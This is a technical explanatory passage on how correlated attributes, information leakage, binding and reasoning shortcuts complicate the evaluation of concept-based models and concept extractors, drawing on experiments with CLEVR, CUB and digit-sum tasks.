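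Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every level of correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there were fewer training images. At a correlation of 0.89, with half the training data, testing on images with only one of the two shapes revealed the problem, as did removing the icosphere and checking whether the prediction changed. A standard test with the same correlation didn't reveal it.

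When the torus and icosphere always appeared together, accuracy was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere. The network had learned the easier shape and used it to predict both labels. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, by contrast, accuracy was 66 per cent for cubes and 78 per cent for spheres, so the network had learned neither properly.

Correlating two shapes could also lower accuracy on other shapes. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77 per cent, although cylinders varied independently. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the network doesn't learn if it can recognise cubes by the tori that appear with them. Training a separate network for each shape raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 percentage points, which supports this explanation.

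An extractor applied to such a network shouldn't find a concept for icospheres, because the network has hardly learned one. But if the test images have the same correlation as the training images, the concept for tori will match the label "icosphere" almost perfectly, and the evaluator would report a concept that the network doesn't have.

Raman and colleagues give a formula for how well a model can predict an attribute it never looks at. Suppose s other attributes can serve as cues, each cue is present in at least a share β of the images, and each gives the right answer at least a share 1 − α of the time. Their bound on the error is

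error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

If the cues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them is present. With five cues, each present in half of the images and right 95 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or 0.08. A detector for a bird's tail colour could then be about 92 per cent accurate without using the tail.

A model's prediction of an attribute can depend on the wrong part of the image even when the attributes are independent. Raman and colleagues also made simple pictures in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently. Their CBMs predicted every shape correctly. But when the researchers changed the pixels outside a shape's region in the most damaging way they could find, the prediction for that shape shifted by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks.

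Such changes can produce pictures unlike any in the data, so the result may be a poor guide to normal behaviour. When the researchers covered a shape instead, the deepest CBM's prediction moved by 0.50 for the relevant shape and only 0.05 for an irrelevant one, as it should. A CEM's prediction moved by 0.38 for the relevant shape and 0.36 for an irrelevant one. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs as one way to reduce the problem because the worst-case changes affected them less, but the CEM did much worse than the deepest CBM on this simpler test.

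### When leakage may be harmless

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage in a 2026 paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. According to Saralajew and colleagues, he argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to let people correct it usefully, provided the extra information stays in the right place. CUB's list is incomplete, since its 112 attributes can't describe everything that distinguishes 200 species.

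Saralajew and colleagues accept this and don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They want researchers to find out where it comes from before crediting it to the concepts. If a score for "curved bill" also reflects how strongly the bill curves, the extra information is still about the bill. But if the score also reflects the colour of the head, the classifier learns to use it as evidence about the head. When a user looks at the bill and corrects the score, the classifier then treats the correction as evidence about the head too. The audit didn't test such corrections, so this harm is plausible but unmeasured.

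The defence is stronger for extracted concepts than for CBMs. A CBM's score for "black wings" is supposed to measure black wings, while an SAE latent has no name until an evaluator gives it one. If a model represents a family of birds, a latent for that family reflects the model accurately, and the mistake is calling it "black wings".

### What CLEVR leaves out

CLEVR has exact labels and nearly independent attributes, so it avoids most of these problems. If a method fails on CLEVR, the labels are therefore unlikely to be the cause. Success is less informative, because the attributes of real objects are rarely so independent.

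CLEVR has the advantage of balanced attributes, which other datasets may not share. The vector for red that Stein and colleagues' extractor produced got worse as they removed red images, so the extractor's near-perfect score on CLEVR depended partly on having enough red objects. Many CUB attributes are much rarer than red is in CLEVR.

Images of single objects also can't test whether a model keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape, a problem known as binding. Consider one scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, and another with a blue cube and a red sphere. Both contain red, blue, a cube and a sphere, so their lists of attributes are identical. Suppose the model represents a scene by adding up the vectors for everything in it:

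- First scene: (red + cube) + (blue + sphere)
- Second scene: (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

The two sums are the same, so no probe or extractor could tell the scenes apart from these embeddings. An extractor could still find all four concepts, match every label and rebuild both embeddings exactly. With one object per image, the sum is enough, because the colour and shape must belong to the same object. To test for binding, an evaluator would have to use pairs of scenes like these and check whether the embeddings distinguish them.

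Researchers often design experiments in ways that avoid the problem. Bortolotti and colleagues cut each object out of its CLEVR scene with an object detector and processed it separately, so the network didn't have to work out which properties belonged together. Raman and colleagues tied each of their labels to a position in the image. Both are reasonable choices, but a good result with either doesn't show whether a single embedding of the whole scene represents the objects separately.

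### When the true concepts can be recovered

Correlation makes concepts harder to recover, but not always impossible. In the four-object example, suppose red objects are more often spheres and blue ones more often cubes, with a correlation of ρ between colour and shape. The variance of the embeddings is then 1 along the colour and shape axes, but 1 + ρ along the diagonal between them. PCA therefore returns the diagonal, a blend of red and sphere, however small the correlation.

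A method that uses the positions of the groups of embeddings, rather than how common each group is, could still succeed. The four kinds of object lie at the corners of a square whose sides run along colour and shape, even if some corners have very few images.

If the data contain no red cubes, only three corners remain. Three corners fit three different parallelograms, so the positions alone don't determine the true directions of colour and shape. Assuming that these directions are perpendicular solves the problem here, because only one of the three parallelograms is a rectangle. If only red spheres and blue cubes remain, no method can separate colour from shape without outside information.

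Bortolotti and colleagues prove a related result for models that learn concepts from class labels alone. They assume that an image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the class. They count the combinations of learned concepts and decision rules that would classify every training example correctly, excluding those that only rename or reorder the true concepts. If there are none, every model that fits the training data perfectly must have learned the true concepts, provided that splitting probability between two sets of concepts can't make its decision rule more confident. If there are any, the model may have learned one of those combinations instead.

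They call these wrong solutions joint reasoning shortcuts. For example, a model trained to classify the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even doesn't need to recognise the digits. It only needs to classify each one as odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 wrong ways to assign the concepts even if the researchers supply the rule for combining them. If the model must also learn the rule, there are about 100,000.

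The same weakness affects the CLEVR task on which their models predicted the classes without learning the labelled concepts. Its rules mention only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow. A model that gets these two right can assign the other six colours to the remaining six names in any way, including giving several colours the same name. There are 6⁶, or 46,656, such assignments, and only 720 keep the six colours distinct. The model that was given the rules learned the concepts only slightly better than the two that had to learn the rules as well.

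A shortcut may become visible only when the model is tested on a new combination. In another experiment, the training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can get all of these right by coding odd as 1 and even as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, but the correct answer is 1. The model's F1 for the class was 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the new ones. Labelling the digits in training raised F1 on the new pairs only to 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the decision rule on the true digits and their correct answers.

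The theorem is about how a model learns concepts rather than how an extractor later finds them, but it helps to interpret a failed match. If the training task allows many shortcuts, the extractor may fail to find a concept because the model never learned it. Researchers can count the shortcuts on CLEVR because they wrote the rules, but they can't do so in the same way on CUB, where nobody has written down a rule for getting from the attributes in a photograph to the species.
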